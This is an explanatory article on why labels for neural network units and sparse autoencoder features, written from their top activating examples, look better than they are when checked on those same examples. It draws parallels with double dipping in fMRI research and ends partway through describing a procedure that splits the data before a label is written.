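# Labeling neurons and features from their strongest activations: circular checks and held-out tests

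## How units in a neural network get labels from their strongest activations

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks, the kind of program behind image recognition and chatbots. Much of their work relies on short labels, such as "dog faces" or "misspelled words", that describe what one small part of a network responds to. Researchers usually write a label by finding the inputs that activate that part most strongly and looking for something those inputs share. Many then test the label on the same inputs, where it nearly always passes.

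### Units, activations and labels

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, does arithmetic on it and passes a new list to the next layer. A neuron is one position in such a list. Its activation is the number at that position for a given input, and a high number means the neuron responded strongly. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied a language model that is tiny by today's standards, with 16 layers and 4,096 neurons of one kind in each. That makes 65,536 neurons that could be labeled.

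Researchers label other things besides neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses *unit* for anything inside a network that gives one number per input. Units include neurons, directions in activation space (weighted sums of many neurons' activations), and features of sparse autoencoders. Most of the recent work on labels is about sparse autoencoder features.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) explains that neurons are hard to label because most respond in several largely unrelated contexts. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to get around this problem. An SAE is a second network trained on the activations of the first. It multiplies a layer's list of activations by a table of learned weights and sets negative results to zero, which gives a much longer list in which nearly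 every entry is zero. A second table of weights then turns the long list back into an approximation of the original. Training rewards an accurate copy and keeps the number of non-zero entries small. Each entry in the long list is an SAE feature, and researchers hope each one stands for a single thing. In the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues worked with, fewer than 60 features are active at a time, and one of those SAEs has 131,000 features in total.

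When this method works, the label is easy to write. In two simple cases from *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a feature that activates on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" relates to mathematics, and one that activates on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" relates to typing errors.

For a vision network, one input is usually an image or a region of one. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A unit produces a number for each token, so a person writing a label sees the token along with some of the text around it. Papers also call labels explanations, descriptions or concepts, and Oikarinen and colleagues say they use all three words for the same thing.

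### The labeling procedure

To find out what a unit responds to, a researcher runs a collection of inputs, called the probing dataset, through the model. This dataset can be the model's own training data or a separate collection. The researcher records the unit's activation on every input and sorts the inputs from highest to lowest activation. The inputs at the top are called the top activating examples. The researcher reads the first ten or twenty, decides what they have in common and writes that down as the label.

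Geva and colleagues did all this by hand. They ran every opening stretch of every training sentence through their model. The sentence "I love dogs", for example, gives three inputs: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". For each of 160 randomly chosen units, they gave a graduate student in language processing the 25 stretches with the highest activation. The student wrote down any pattern that appeared in at least three of them. One unit's pattern was text ending in the word "substitutes", and another's was television shows.

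The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 units, with an average of 3.6 per unit. Between 65% and 80% of the stretches of text fitted some pattern. These results are more impressive if it is hard to find three stretches out of 25 that have something in common, given that the reader can choose any common feature. Geva and colleagues treated three as strong evidence, reasoning that sentences drawn at random would be unlikely to agree that often.

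### Where the practice came from and why it lasts

The procedure comes from vision research. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) describes it in nearly its present form. Researchers pick one unit, run about 10 million image regions through the network, sort the regions by the unit's activation, remove overlapping ones and display those at the top. The paper shows the top 16 regions for each of six units. Some units look clean, with a row of people or a row of text, but one has both dog faces and arrays of dots.

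*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) compared the images that most activate single neurons with the images that score highest along random directions in activation space. The two sets looked equally meaningful. Similarity among a neuron's top images is therefore poor evidence that the neuron is the right thing to label, though it may still tell you something about how the network arranges images.

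The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) describes looking at the nine images that most strongly activate a unit as common practice, but warns that they may show only one of several kinds of thing the unit responds to. Language researchers adopted the method for text, and since 2023 they have increasingly used language models to read the examples and write the labels.

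Labels are generated automatically because there are too many features for people to read through. A typical SAE has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, according to Kim and colleagues, and a large model can have many SAEs. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the insides of models, offers a search over 50 million units and shows each unit's top activations on its page. Lin (2025), who founded the site, writes in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that its automatic labels are meant to let visitors grasp a feature quickly without reading its top activations, but that they are often inaccurate.

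Machine labels are also cheap. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI put the price of labeling 1.5 million features of GPT-2, an old, small language model, at $1,300 to $8,500, depending on which model wrote the labels. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing the labels alone costs $200 per million features. Careful human judgment costs far more. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that having three people judge every image in a probing dataset against a single label would cost around $600. That cost helps explain why people look at only the top few examples.

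Top activating examples remain the standard starting point for labeling a feature. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses them to produce a baseline label, which a program then tries to improve. The program writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them through the model and revises the label. One baseline label was "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". It left out the most important fact, that the text was in informal French.

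Cases like that are more persuasive than the study's headline numbers. A revised label ranked first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model. But the study compared each baseline label with up to four revisions, and if all five labels were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance.

### The circular check

A circular check tests a label on the examples it came from. Suppose a researcher runs a year of local newspaper reports through a language model and collects the ten sentences that activate one unit most strongly. The sentences describe a gale, a flood, a ferry stuck in port and similar events, so the researcher labels the unit "bad weather". The researcher then checks whether each of the ten sentences is about bad weather. All ten are, but the researcher chose the label to fit those same sentences.

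The label "bad weather" was bound to score ten out of ten because the researcher chose it to fit those ten sentences. If two of them had been about football, the researcher would have chosen a label that covered football too. Other labels could score just as well. If each sentence also names a town and gives a number, such as a wind speed or a depth of water, then "place names with numbers" also gets ten out of ten. The two labels imply different responses to a report on house prices in Dover, and rereading the storm sentences can't show which label is right. Neuroscientists use the term "double dipping" for the mistake of using one dataset both to select something and to test it.

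Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used a check of this kind in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They showed paid online workers the 60 images that most activated a unit, cropped to the regions that activated it. The workers named the theme of the images, then marked which of the same 60 did not belong. Zhou and colleagues called the share that did belong the unit's "precision", a word that later papers on labels use for a different quantity. Around 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%.

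As a safeguard, the study included three images with strongly negative activations, which workers had to reject before they could submit their answers. This check catches inattentive workers but does little to catch wrong labels, because three images from the opposite end of the scale will look out of place under almost any theme. For further evidence, the study also ran the networks on 8,220 separate images in which the objects were already annotated.

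Checking a label against the inputs it came from is still circular when new people do the checking. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, perhaps the most common way to evaluate a label is to show raters a unit's top inputs and ask whether the label fits them. If the label came from those same inputs, the raters' agreement mostly confirms that its author described them accurately.

The obvious way to avoid a circular check is to test the label on held-out examples, meaning inputs that played no part in writing it. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend this separation. The term has a different meaning in some older papers. In *Rich feature hierarchies* and *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, "held-out" images are images that the network did not see in training. If a researcher writes a label from such images and then tests it on the same images, the check is still circular.

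### Four ways a fitting label can be wrong

A label can fit all of a unit's top activating examples and still fail in any of four ways. Each could affect the label for the invented weather unit.

- The label fits those examples by chance. The unit really responds to place names with numbers, and the ten sentences at the top happened to be about storms.
- The label is too broad. The unit responds to wind and ignores fog, snow and heat. Every top example is still an example of bad weather. Oikarinen and colleagues give the case of a unit that activates on dogs and cats but not on bears, monkeys or flamingos. "Animal" describes its top images just as truly as "pet" does.
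- The label holds only for the strongest activations. Storms fill the top of the list, but further down, where the unit is still active, the sentences are about strikes and traffic jams. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from top examples alone often describe those examples accurately and miss the rest of what activates the feature.
- The label holds only in that dataset. Run a shelf of novels through the same model, and the unit's top sentences are family quarrels. Something very like this happened to Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, who found a neuron that seemed to be about the meaning of songs in one collection of text and about historical events in another.

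Each fault needs its own test. Held-out top examples from the same newspaper can expose a label that fits by chance, since a coincidence among ten sentences probably won't recur in the next ten. They can't expose a label that is too broad, because if the unit responds only to gales, the new examples will also be about gales and will still fit the label "bad weather". To catch that, a tester has to use the label to choose sentences, such as ones about fog and snow, and check whether the unit activates on them. To find out whether the label holds at lower activations, the tester has to read examples from further down the list. A label that is true only of newspaper text will keep passing until someone tests it on text from another source.

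## Double dipping in neuroscience: selecting and testing on the same data

Neuroscientists encountered the circular check in brain scanning well before anyone was labeling SAE features, and they worked out its statistics in more detail. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, a rough sign of neural activity, in small cubes of brain called voxels. One image contains tens or hundreds of thousands of voxels, too many to discuss in a paper, so researchers select those that respond in some interesting way, call them a region of interest, and analyze that region further.

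Double dipping means using the same measurements for selection and testing. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues explained why this goes wrong, showed that it can produce strong results from random numbers, and counted how many published papers had done it.

### Why selection distorts a result

Every measurement combines a true response with noise. Suppose a researcher wants voxels that respond more to faces than to houses, so they measure the difference in each voxel and keep the voxels where it is largest. Some of these voxels do respond more to faces, but others were selected because their noise happened to favor faces during that scan. If the researcher then uses the same scan to average the difference over the selected voxels, that noise inflates the average. In a new scan, the noise would be different and would roughly cancel out.

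In a brain with no face preference anywhere, the true difference for every voxel is zero. If the noise in the measured differences follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the researcher keeps the top 1% of voxels, those voxels will still show an average difference of about 2.7.

According to Kriegeskorte and colleagues, double dipping distorts results whenever the test statistic is not independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis. The selection criterion is the number the researcher uses to choose voxels, the test statistic is the number the researcher then calculates from the chosen voxels, and the null hypothesis is that the effect being tested does not exist. To apply the condition, a researcher can assume there is no effect and ask whether choosing voxels this way would still push the test statistic in one direction. In the faces example it would,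 because the criterion and the statistic are the same number.

A simulation in the paper's supplement gave 500 imaginary neurons or voxels random responses to four conditions, grouped them by the condition with the highest response, and plotted each group's average. Although the responses were random, each group seemed to respond strongly to its own condition, with small error bars. Checking a label against the same activations used to choose it is the same mistake.

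The mistake is much older than fMRI. In 1950 a researcher named Cureton picked the questions for a psychological test by how well they predicted an outcome, then measured the test's accuracy on the same data. The test appeared accurate even though the outcomes were random, and Cureton dismissed accuracy figures obtained this way as "baloney."

Andy's Brain Book's *Appendix B* recounts a more recent case involving the fusiform face area, a brain region known for responding to faces. Researchers chose voxels by their responses and found a pattern of selective activity in them. Critics pointed out that voxels from outside the brain would show the same pattern if chosen the same way.

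### Decoding a task from random numbers

For their first main demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues used real scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers aimed to decode the kind of object and the judgment task, which means guessing them from the pattern of responses across voxels in the inferior temporal cortex.

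The researchers first used all the scans to select every voxel that distinguished any two conditions at p < 0.001, meaning that noise alone would produce such a large difference in a given comparison less than once in a thousand tries. They split the data only after this selection, using odd-numbered runs (a run is one continuous stretch of scanning) for training and even-numbered runs for testing. For each pair of conditions, they assigned a test pattern to the condition whose training pattern it correlated with more closely, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

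Decoding was more than 90% accurate for both the kind of object and the task. The researchers then replaced the scans with random numbers and got equivalent results.

When they chose the voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75%, which was still significant and agreed with an earlier study. Double dipping had therefore exaggerated one real effect and apparently produced a false one, and the original accuracy figures did not show which was real.

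This analysis cleanly separated a held-out test set, but only after choosing voxels on all the data. A voxel that shows a large difference across all the scans will usually show it in both the odd and the even runs, so this selection makes the two halves agree even when both are noise.

### Finding a difference that was not there

The paper's other main demonstration tests whether a stricter selection step solves the problem, using a simulated brain of 18,000 voxels. A block of 100 voxels at the center responded equally to conditions A and B, but not to C or D. The researchers added noise and searched for voxels that responded more to A than to D. They set the threshold so that a search through pure noise would find any voxels only 5% of the time.

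The search found the active block, apart from errors in some voxels at its edges. The researchers then used the same data to test whether the region responded more to A than to B. The true difference was zero, so a valid test should be significant at the 0.05 level in about 5 of 100 simulations, and at the 0.01 level in about 1. Their test was significant in 20 simulations at the 0.05 level and in 9 at the 0.01 level.

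The distortion came from the region's edges, where some voxels were included because noise had raised their response to A. The same noise made A look stronger than B. This distortion is milder than the one in the decoding example, but in a way it is more worrying, because the region was real and the search followed the rules.

### How common the error is

Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals (*Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Neuroscience*, *Neuron* and the *Journal of Neuroscience*) published in 2008. They found at least one double-dipped analysis in 57 of them, or 42%. Another 20 papers gave too little information to tell.

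Each of the 57 papers contained at least one such analysis, but the researchers did not conclude that the papers were wrong. A paper's main claim could rest on something else, and they had no way to measure how large the distortions were. They suspected that the most common forms of the error were the milder ones. They called circularity "the error that beautifies results" and explained that it is common because selection makes data look more like the hypothesis, which pleases authors, reviewers and editors.

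Later evidence is patchier. Button's *Double-dipping revisited* (2019) looked at the field's progress after ten years. According to a summary in Scientifically Sound's *Double dipping in science*, it found that few MRI studies register their analysis plans in advance compared with other neuroscience research. *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia*, a 2020 review of 86 imaging studies of language after a stroke, names ten that defined their regions circularly. Eight of those defined a region in one group of people and then compared that group with another.

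*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (2023) reports that 56% of the studies it evaluated contained a "circular analysis of knowledge". This figure is higher, but it counts a related error, distinct from double dipping, that can make findings look newer or more important than they are. None of these sources repeats the 2008 count, so they don't show whether double dipping has become rarer.

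Double dipping also occurs outside fMRI. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* quotes an early study of electrical brain activity in which the researchers openly said that they chose their time windows after inspecting the waves. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example with single neurons. Researchers find no overall change after some manipulation, so they group the neurons by their activity before it, and the neurons that started low now seem to rise. Noise alone would produce this, since a neuron whose measured activity was unusually low once will probably have a higher measurement the next time.

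### The dispute over very high correlations

*Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) caused much more controversy than the other paper from that year, partly because it first circulated under the title "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience". It looked at studies that correlated people's brain activity with their scores on measures such as anxiety or empathy. Some of these studies reported extremely high correlations, including one of 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and the response of one brain area to angry speech.

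Vul and colleagues thought these correlations were too high given how noisy the measures were. The expected correlation between two noisy measures is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree. They put the reliability of personality measures at about 0.8 and that of fMRI at about 0.7, so even a perfect relationship should give a correlation of only about 0.74.

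To find out where the higher numbers came from, they wrote to the researchers behind 55 papers and got details for 53. In 28 of those, the team had correlated every voxel with the personality score, kept the voxels with high correlations, and reported the correlation in just those voxels.

Vul and colleagues simulated this procedure with 10 people, 10,000 voxels and pure noise. With so few people, a voxel needs a correlation above 0.7 to pass the threshold they used, so any voxel that passes will look like a strong result. They also applied the procedure to the stock market, correlating the temperature on Adak Island, Alaska, with 3,315 stocks and other financial instruments over ten trading days. The best matches had an average correlation of −0.87.

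The error can also create an apparent difference between groups. One study of jealousy found a brain area where activity correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, and another where the correlations were 0.88 in women and −0.07 in men. The researchers had chosen the first area for its high correlation in men and the second for its high correlation in women. This biased the correlation upward for only one sex in each area, and random data selected the same way could show the same pattern.

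### Detecting an effect and estimating its size

Critics mainly replied that these studies had been looking for where in the brain a correlation exists, and had done that properly. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, point out that brain imaging has standard corrections for running so many tests at once. One kind limits the chance of any false voxel in the whole brain to 5%, while another limits false voxels to at most 5% of those found, on average. If a study used such a correction, most or all of the voxels it found are real, and simulations of pure noise are irrelevant.

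Vul and colleagues accepted much of this. In *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies”*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) say they see nothing wrong with using a properly corrected search to find correlations that differ from zero. They add that some published corrections were faulty. One common method was supposed to make false findings extremely rare, but when they simulated it with one study's settings, pure noise produced a finding nearly every time. Most of the papers they surveyed did not make that mistake.

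A valid search still overstates the size of the effects it finds. Suppose the true correlation in some voxel is 0.5, and the study is so small that only a measured correlation above 0.7 counts as significant. Whenever this study detects the effect, it will report a correlation above 0.7, so it will be right that the effect exists but overstate its size. A stricter threshold reduces false detections but makes the overstatement worse, because chance must inflate the measurement even more for it to pass.

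Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, mostly blames this combination of small samples and strict thresholds. The sample sizes in the survey fit that explanation, since the studies that reported correlations of 0.8 had 12 participants on average and none had more than 16.

Nobody in the dispute denied that the correlations were inflated, but they disagreed about how much. In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) compared the circular correlations in the survey with the sound ones, put the bias at about 0.12, and called it "rather modest". The comparison is weak because the sound correlations came from different studies, which had mostly been published because they found something significant.

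Reanalyzing the same data is a better test, but Vul and colleagues knew of only one case, in which a correlation of about 0.81 dropped to about 0.56. The share of variation explained fell from 66% to 31%. That is a large drop, but we can't tell from one example what is typical.

The critics also said that the published correlations only described a significance test and that nobody meant them as estimates of strength. This is hard to reconcile with the papers. A 2005 paper that Lieberman co-wrote used a circular correlation to report that activity in one brain area explained 74% of the variation in a bodily skill, compared with 16% for a questionnaire. It suggested that such methods could explain much more of human behavior than questionnaires do.

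People from both camps eventually wrote a paper together, *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues). In it, five researchers, including Nichols and Vul, each answered 14 questions in at most 100 words and then listed what they agreed on. They agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of an effect's size, and that drawing statistical conclusions from a circular analysis is never acceptable. They thought slight distortions were common and severe errors less so. They did not agree on whether circular estimates should appear in papers at all, even with a warning.

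### Remedies

The most dependable remedy is to choose voxels with one set of data and test them with another. Researchers can then select voxels by any criterion, including the effect being tested, because the noise that helped a voxel get chosen is absent from the test data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend dividing fMRI data into odd and even runs. Dividing a single run into odd and even images would not work, because noise carries over from one image to the next and the two halves would share it.

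Splitting the data leaves less for each step. Cross-validation makes up for some of this loss. The researcher divides the data into several parts, tests on one part after selecting with the rest, and repeats until every part has been used for testing. The researcher has to redo the selection from scratch each time. Choosing the voxels once using all the data, and cross-validating only the later steps, would repeat the mistake in the decoding example.

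How different the second dataset must be depends on the claim. Nichols and his coauthors agreed in the joint paper that new runs from the same people are enough for a conclusion about those people, but a conclusion about people in general needs new people. Nichols doubted that researchers usually have the resources to do everything twice, and thought they should decide whether to locate an effect or measure it at a place they already know.

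The other remedy keeps a single dataset but uses a selection criterion that is independent of the test. Choosing a region purely by anatomy is safe. Choosing voxels by their total response to A and B, and then testing the difference between A and B, is safe only in some experiments. If the noise is independent from one measurement to the next, the covariance between the noise in the total and the noise in the difference is proportional to 1/*n*<sub>A</sub> − 1/*n*<sub>B</sub>, where *n* is the number of measurements of each condition, so it is zero only when the numbers are equal. With more measurements of A, the average for B is noisier, so selecting on the total favors voxels where noise has raised the average for B, which makes the response to B look stronger than it is.

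Because such effects are hard to foresee, Kriegeskorte and colleagues put the burden on the researcher to explain why the selection cannot have biased the result. They also suggest running the whole analysis, including the selection, on random numbers. If an effect appears, some part of the analysis is circular, though this test can miss some kinds of circularity.

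## Why a label fits the examples it was written from

Choosing a label for a unit is the same kind of selection as choosing voxels in a brain scan. Even if none of the possible labels had anything to do with the unit, the best-fitting one would still score well on the examples used to choose it, so labeling also fails the test that Kriegeskorte and colleagues set for brain scans.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares interpretability with neuroscience. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Their analysis did not correct for testing so many voxels, so it found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper argues that interpretability has a similar problem. When the data fit several explanations equally well, a researcher with more explanations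 to choose from is more likely to end up with a false one.

That paper is about interpretability in general, so applying the idea of double dipping to labels is an argument by analogy. The paper also exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses. By that standard, researchers can use the top examples to think of a label, as long as they don't also count those examples as confirmation.

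Leavitt and Morcos (2020) similarly warned in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that looking through examples can work like a Rorschach test, in which researchers find what they already believed.

### Where the chance comes from

The analogy is imperfect because a network has no measurement noise. Two scans of the same person looking at the same picture will differ, so a neuroscientist can get a fresh test by repeating the scan. A trained network gives the same activation for the same input every time, apart from tiny rounding differences, so running the same sentences through it again doesn't provide a fresh test.

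The circular check gives a correct result about the examples themselves. In the invented newspaper case, the ten sentences do activate the unit most strongly, and they are about bad weather. The error comes from assuming that the label also holds for sentences outside the dataset. Chance plays a part because the dataset depends on which sentences the newspaper happened to print that year.

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, accounts for this kind of chance when measuring how strongly each neuron responds to a concept, such as a particular Python command, across many generated prompts. Since the result depends on the prompts, Wilam generates a second set from the same recipe and uses the disagreement between the two sets as the unit of noise. A difference smaller than that could just come from the choice of prompts.

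In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of examples can affect labels. They had a language model label SAE features and scored the labels, then repeated this with different random draws of activating examples. In simulation scoring, one of the methods they used, a model predicts a unit's activations from the label alone, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. On Pythia-160M, a very small language model, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance in this score. The SAE's design accounted for less than 7%, although researchers often use such scores to compare designs.

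The ten features that scored highest on one draw of examples did not reliably overlap with the top ten on another. The labels seem to have changed less, since an automatic measure of their similarity in meaning stayed high across draws. Much of the instability may therefore come from the examples used for scoring. Either way, one small draw is a poor basis for deciding which features have good labels.

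### Searching through 1,000 labels

The other source of chance is the number of labels a researcher could have chosen. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate labels, each true of 20% of all sentences and none related to the unit. Suppose also that the labels are independent, so knowing whether one fits a sentence doesn't help predict whether the others do.

Each of these labels should fit about two of the ten top examples. The probability that a given label fits at least seven is 0.00086, but with 1,000 labels, the probability that at least one of them fits seven or more is 1 − (1 − 0.00086)<sup>1000</sup>, or about 58%. A researcher who picks that label and rereads the ten examples will find that it fits at least seven of them, though it should fit only about two of ten new examples.

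A perfect score is much harder to get by luck. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 labels fits all ten examples is about one in 10,000. But people also write labels that combine two ideas, such as "weather or sport". The 1,000 labels make 499,500 pairs of the form "A or B". Each pair is true of 36% of sentences, so on average about 18 of them would fit all ten examples by chance.

The risk that a label fits by chance also depends on how specific it is. A label that is true of only 1% of sentences has about a one in a trillion chance of fitting seven of ten unrelated examples, so even a search through millions of such labels would be unlikely to produce a false match. Coincidence is therefore an implausible explanation when all ten examples contain the same rare word, but it is much more plausible when the label is as broad as "formal language" or "descriptions of change".

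A lenient standard for what counts as a pattern makes coincidence more likely. Geva and colleagues accepted any pattern that appeared in at least three of 25 stretches of text. With 1,000 unrelated labels, each true of 1% of texts, about two would meet that standard by chance. Their patterns may still be real, and many probably appeared in far more than three stretches. But finding at least one pattern for every unit is weaker evidence than it sounds, especially as people also report patterns in random sentences.

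### Two methods that search automatically

Some labeling methods make the search explicit, so we can see how large it is. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, used images in which people had already marked 1,105 concepts, such as water and blue. Their program combined concepts with "and", "or" and "not" to form labels. It scored each label by the number of pixels where the unit was active and the label was true, divided by the number where at least one of those held.

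The best single concept had an average score of 0.059, and allowing combinations of up to ten concepts raised this to 0.099. The score could not fall, because the larger search still included all the single concepts and Mu and Andreas measured the gain on the same data they had searched.

At least some of the gain from longer labels looks real. The best single-concept label for one unit was "bullring", but with longer labels it became clear that the unit responded to most kinds of sports field. Mu and Andreas also used the labels to predict how pasting patches into an image would change the model's output, and a label that fitted by luck would be unlikely to predict that.

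Their labels for a language model seem more likely to fit by chance. The program had only 10,000 sentence pairs and more than 4,000 basic concepts, and scores were still rising when labels had more than 30 parts. One unit seemed to respond when the two sentences shared most of their words, but two extra conditions at the end of its label also made the label true whenever the first sentence contained "basket" or "tv". Those conditions may only describe a few sentence pairs that happened to be in the dataset.

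In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023), Bykov, Kopf and colleagues labeled a unit by comparing 1,473 concepts on 50,000 images and choosing the one with the highest AUC. The AUC is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the unit more strongly than a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance. They then calculated a p-value for the chosen concept on the same images to show that the match was not random.

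An ordinary p-value does not correct for the search. If none of the 1,473 concepts were related to the unit, about 74 of them would still be significant at the 0.05 level, and the program would pick the best of those.

Although the p-value is the wrong test, the labels in the paper are probably not due to chance. Most of the concepts have 50 images each, and the best of 1,000 unrelated concepts of that size would reach an AUC of only about 0.63. One unit in the paper, labeled as recreational vehicles, trailer trucks or garbage trucks, has an AUC of 0.96, which is too high for the search over concepts to explain.

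### Labeling as learning in reverse

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treated labeling as a problem that machine learning theory already covers. Researchers search for a label that matches a unit's activations, much as a training program searches for a network that matches the right answers people supply. A network usually does better on its training data than on new data, and existing formulas put an upper bound on the difference. Yan and colleagues adapted those formulas to labels.

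The analysis starts with a set of candidate labels, *C*, and a measure of how well a label matches a unit. Each label has a score on the probing dataset and a true score, which is what it would get on the whole population of inputs that the dataset came from. The generalization gap is the largest amount by which any label in *C* scores higher on the dataset than its true score. If the gap is small, the winning label's true score is at most slightly lower than its score on the dataset, no matter how the researcher found the label.

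To limit the gap, Yan and colleagues first consider a single label and then allow for the search. One example is recall, the share of a unit's activating inputs that fit the label (Yan and colleagues call this precision and use "recall" for a different share). If a researcher measures the recall of one label on *n* independently drawn activating inputs, the probability that the measurement is off by *t* or more is at most 2e<sup>−2*nt*²</sup>, by Hoeffding's inequality.

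With many labels, any of them could be badly off. The probability that at least one is off can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. So to keep the total risk below some small number δ, each of the |*C*| labels gets a risk of δ/|*C*|. Setting Hoeffding's expression equal to that and solving for *t* gives the error term:

√( ln(2|*C*|/δ) / (2*n*) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, every label's measured recall is within this distance of its true recall. For δ = 0.05, the error terms are:

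| Labels in the search | 10 activating inputs | 100 activating inputs | 1,000 activating inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fixed in advance | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Suppose a researcher searches 1,000 labels and finds one that fits all ten inputs. The theorem guarantees only that the label fits at least 27% of the inputs that activate the unit. If the researcher had chosen the label before seeing the inputs, the guarantee would be 57%.

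These guarantees are cautious. For a single fixed label that fits ten out of ten, an exact calculation gives 69%. The union bound also treats every label as a separate chance of error, even though labels such as "dog" and "pet" mostly succeed or fail together. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their bound ignores these relations between labels.

The table also shows that collecting more examples helps more than shortening the list of labels. Going from 1,000 labels to a million requires only about 65% more inputs for the same error. But only inputs that activate the unit count, so if a feature is active on one token in 10,000, a researcher needs about ten million tokens to find 1,000 activating ones.

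### What their simulations tested

Yan and colleagues checked the theory with simulated units and labels whose true scores they knew. In the main simulation, the unit was active on 5% of inputs and had 1,000 candidate labels. The rarest label was true of about one input in 10,000, and the most common was true of one in ten. They picked the label with the highest measured score and recorded how far its true score fell below the best label's true score. They repeated this 1,000 times for each dataset size and took the 95th percentile of the shortfalls.

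The shortfall shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, as the theory predicts, so quadrupling the data roughly halves it. This held for every measure of fit tested, although some needed much more data than others.

The result is reassuring about choosing among labels, but it doesn't measure how much a circular check exaggerates a label's score. That exaggeration is the difference between one label's measured and true scores, whereas the shortfall compares the true scores of two labels. If every label in the set is useless, the chosen one may be nearly as good as the best and still look far better than it is.

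The simulation also differed from the worked example, where the 1,000 labels were unrelated to the unit. Yan and colleagues drew each label's overlap with the unit evenly from zero to the maximum possible, so most labels had a strong real connection to the unit, and the search always had a good label to find.

Yan and colleagues also labeled units in a real vision network using 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 images. One unit's labels at the four sizes were "merchandising", "slogan", "signage" and "signage". Another's included "sculpture", "reptiles" and "python". They judged that the labels became more accurate with more images, but these are a few examples judged by eye. The examples do show that a label can depend on how many images the researcher used. The paper also gives a way to measure this instability by resampling the images.

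### Where the theorem stops applying

Yan and colleagues assume that the inputs are independent random draws. A unit's top ten examples are the ten strongest in the dataset, so they aren't a random sample of the inputs that activate it. The guarantees in the table apply only if the researcher samples randomly from all the activating inputs, or from those above a threshold for strong activation set in advance. In the second case, the guarantees cover only inputs above the threshold. Independence is even harder to achieve with text, because ten sentences from one article about a storm provide much less evidence than ten from different articles.

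They also assume a finite set of labels. That suits programs that choose from a list, but the right label may not be on it. Bykov and colleagues' method labeled one unit "African chameleon". When they added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and made "Chinese text" a possible label, the method chose that instead, with an AUC of 0.99. The theorem covers only how the labels on the list compare, so more images of the original kind would not have helped.

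People and language models usually write labels in their own words, so there is no list to count. Counting every string of ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000 gives 10<sup>40</sup> labels, but this greatly exaggerates the search because almost all of those strings are nonsense that nobody would write. With that count, the error term for ten examples would be about 2.2, which is useless because recall ranges from 0 to 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 4,800 activating inputs.

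Counting only the labels that the researcher consciously considered gives too low a number. Someone who reads the ten storm sentences may think of "bad weather" immediately and never consider anything else, but the count should also include every label they might have written for a different set of examples, and nobody knows how to count those. The problem goes away if the researcher writes the label first and then draws new examples to test it, because then only one label is being tested.

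## Writing the label on one set of examples and scoring it on another

Held-out examples can expose a chance fit only if they stay separate from the examples used to write the label. It is easy to mix the two sets by accident, and published pipelines split their data in quite different ways.

### The procedure

The safest time to split a dataset is before anyone looks at the unit's activations. For the invented weather unit, the researcher could randomly assign each week of newspaper reports to a writing half or a testing half. They would then find the ten sentences in the writing half that activate the unit most strongly, read them, and write the label "bad weather".

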